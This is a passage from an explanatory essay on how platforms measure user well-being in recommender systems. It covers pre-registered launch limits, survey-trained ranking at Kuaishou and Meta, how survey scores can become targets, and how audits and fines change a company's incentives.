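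The first version helps students hand in homework, but it breaks the second rule, so the team stops the launch. The team then limits the alert to required exercises, sends it no later than seven in the evening and runs the test again. The revised alert brings in less than half as many extra visits as the first version, but almost as much extra homework.

With 2,000 replies from each group, the rule would stop a harmless feature about 3 percent of the time and miss a true rise of three points nearly one time in five. The company could also have chosen different limits, because statistics can't determine how much lost sleep one more completed exercise is worth. But if the team had chosen the limit after seeing the result, it could easily have decided that three points was acceptable. For a similar reason, Stray and colleagues named ten outcomes before they tested their alternative feeds, and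 one of the ten showed that people's experiences had become slightly worse.

### Does a better metric only move the problem?

The review above takes weeks, and a recommender has to rank videos in a fraction of a second. Several companies have therefore followed YouTube in training their systems to predict survey answers. At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, asked viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" The question appeared on about 0.5 percent of views, and fewer than 2 percent of those led to a response:

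0.005 × 0.02 = 0.0001

Users gave fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views. The team built a separate part of the model for these answers so that the much larger amount of data on clicks and watch time wouldn't outweigh them. In a seven-day test in one part of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.9 percent and watch time by 0.6 percent.

The question appeared only after a viewer had watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so people who left at once could not report that they were dissatisfied. Li and colleagues also checked the survey by confirming that satisfied viewers engaged more. That is a reasonable test of whether people understood the question, but the survey is most useful when satisfaction and engagement differ.

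Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar system, which asks people how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules predicted a match, they were right only 48.3 percent of the time, compared with 63.2 percent for the new model. In a test on more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4 percent, low ratings fell by 6.8 percent and total engagement rose by 5.2 percent. So the older engagement signals had been a poor guide to people's interests, and Meta corrected them without losing engagement.

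Companies also choose which question to ask. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Retentive Relevance*, all of them at Meta, compared three questions about recommended videos. They wanted to know which answers would help predict whether a person came back the next day:

| Question | Accuracy of predicting next-day return |
|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
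| Does it match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% |

They chose the last question and used predicted answers to it in ranking. Visits per user rose by 0.03 percent, and people reported less content and marked fewer videos "not interested". Users probably benefited, but a person who can't stay away from the app could also truthfully answer "very likely". Of the three questions, "worth your time" came closest to measuring user value, but it was dropped because it didn't help to predict return visits, so the survey became a better way of pursuing the old target.

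A survey score can also become a target. Suppose 80 users rate an app 4 and 20 rate it 2, an average of 3.6. If half of the unhappy users leave, the average rises to 3.8 although the app hasn't improved. A team can also raise the score by asking when users are likely to be pleased or by rewording the question. Cunningham and colleagues mention claims by former Facebook employees that the company picked the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers agreed with its existing measures of misinformation. That helped Facebook demote false posts, but it shows how a company can look for a question that will get the answers it wants.

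Even so, a survey doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using. In the earlier model of useful and compulsive minutes, a unit of effort bought 1 useful minute or 3 compulsive ones, and time spent counted both in full. Let a survey-based metric count each compulsive minute as only k of a useful one:

M = u + k · c

A unit of effort now adds 1 to the metric if the team spends it on useful minutes and 3k if the team spends it on compulsive ones, where k is the share of compulsive minutes that the survey mistakes for useful ones. The team will choose useful minutes as long as k is below one third, so a survey that mistakes a quarter of compulsive minutes for useful ones is accurate enough. But if the team learns to produce 5 compulsive minutes with the same effort, those minutes add 1.25 to the metric under the same survey, and the team goes back to making compulsive features.

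A better metric solves the problem for a while, and how long it lasts depends on how hard the team optimizes for it. One reader on Commoncog's forum argues that every metric eventually stops being useful and that companies should review and replace theirs regularly. Companies can also keep one survey question out of model training and bonus calculations. If the training score keeps rising but the answers to that question don't improve, the metric needs to be replaced.

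### When revenue outweighs the remedies

All these remedies give a company better information, and some make that information easier to act on. They work best when harming users eventually costs the company money, as poor ads did at Google. They are much weaker when the people harmed keep coming back, or when part of the harm falls on parents and schools.

Suppose a feature will earn a company $100 million and do $150 million of harm, of which the company bears only $15 million through lost users. Even if an internal review found all the harm, the company would still come out $85 million ahead by launching. Some executives would refuse anyway, but others would point out that a competitor would then launch the same feature and take their users.

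A fine can change this calculation, but only if somebody is likely to discover the harm. If the chance of discovery is one in four, the fine has to exceed

$85 million / 0.25 = $340 million

to make the launch unprofitable on average. If outside auditors raise the chance to one in two, $170 million is enough. Audits and penalties therefore reinforce each other. An auditor like the one in Meta's settlement can check whether a company's figures are right and whether it followed its own launch rules. But an auditor can't inspect a survey that nobody ran, and lawsuits have given companies a reason not to run one. A law could remove that choice by requiring every large platform to ask the same questions of a random sample of users and to publish the answers. Since the rule would cover competitors too, no company would look worse merely because it had asked.

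Rules about measurement are easier to defend than rules about what a feed should contain. Reasonable people will disagree about whether less partisan hostility is worth a slightly less enjoyable feed, and a regulator that required one outcome would make that choice for everyone.

Regulators' targets can fail in the same ways as a company's. Meta has agreed to answer 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. It could meet that target by hiring more reviewers, which would improve the system, or by sending quick rejections, which would distort it. An auditor couldn't tell from response times alone which Meta had done. The auditor could also write to a few hundred of the teenagers a week later and ask whether the problem had stopped.
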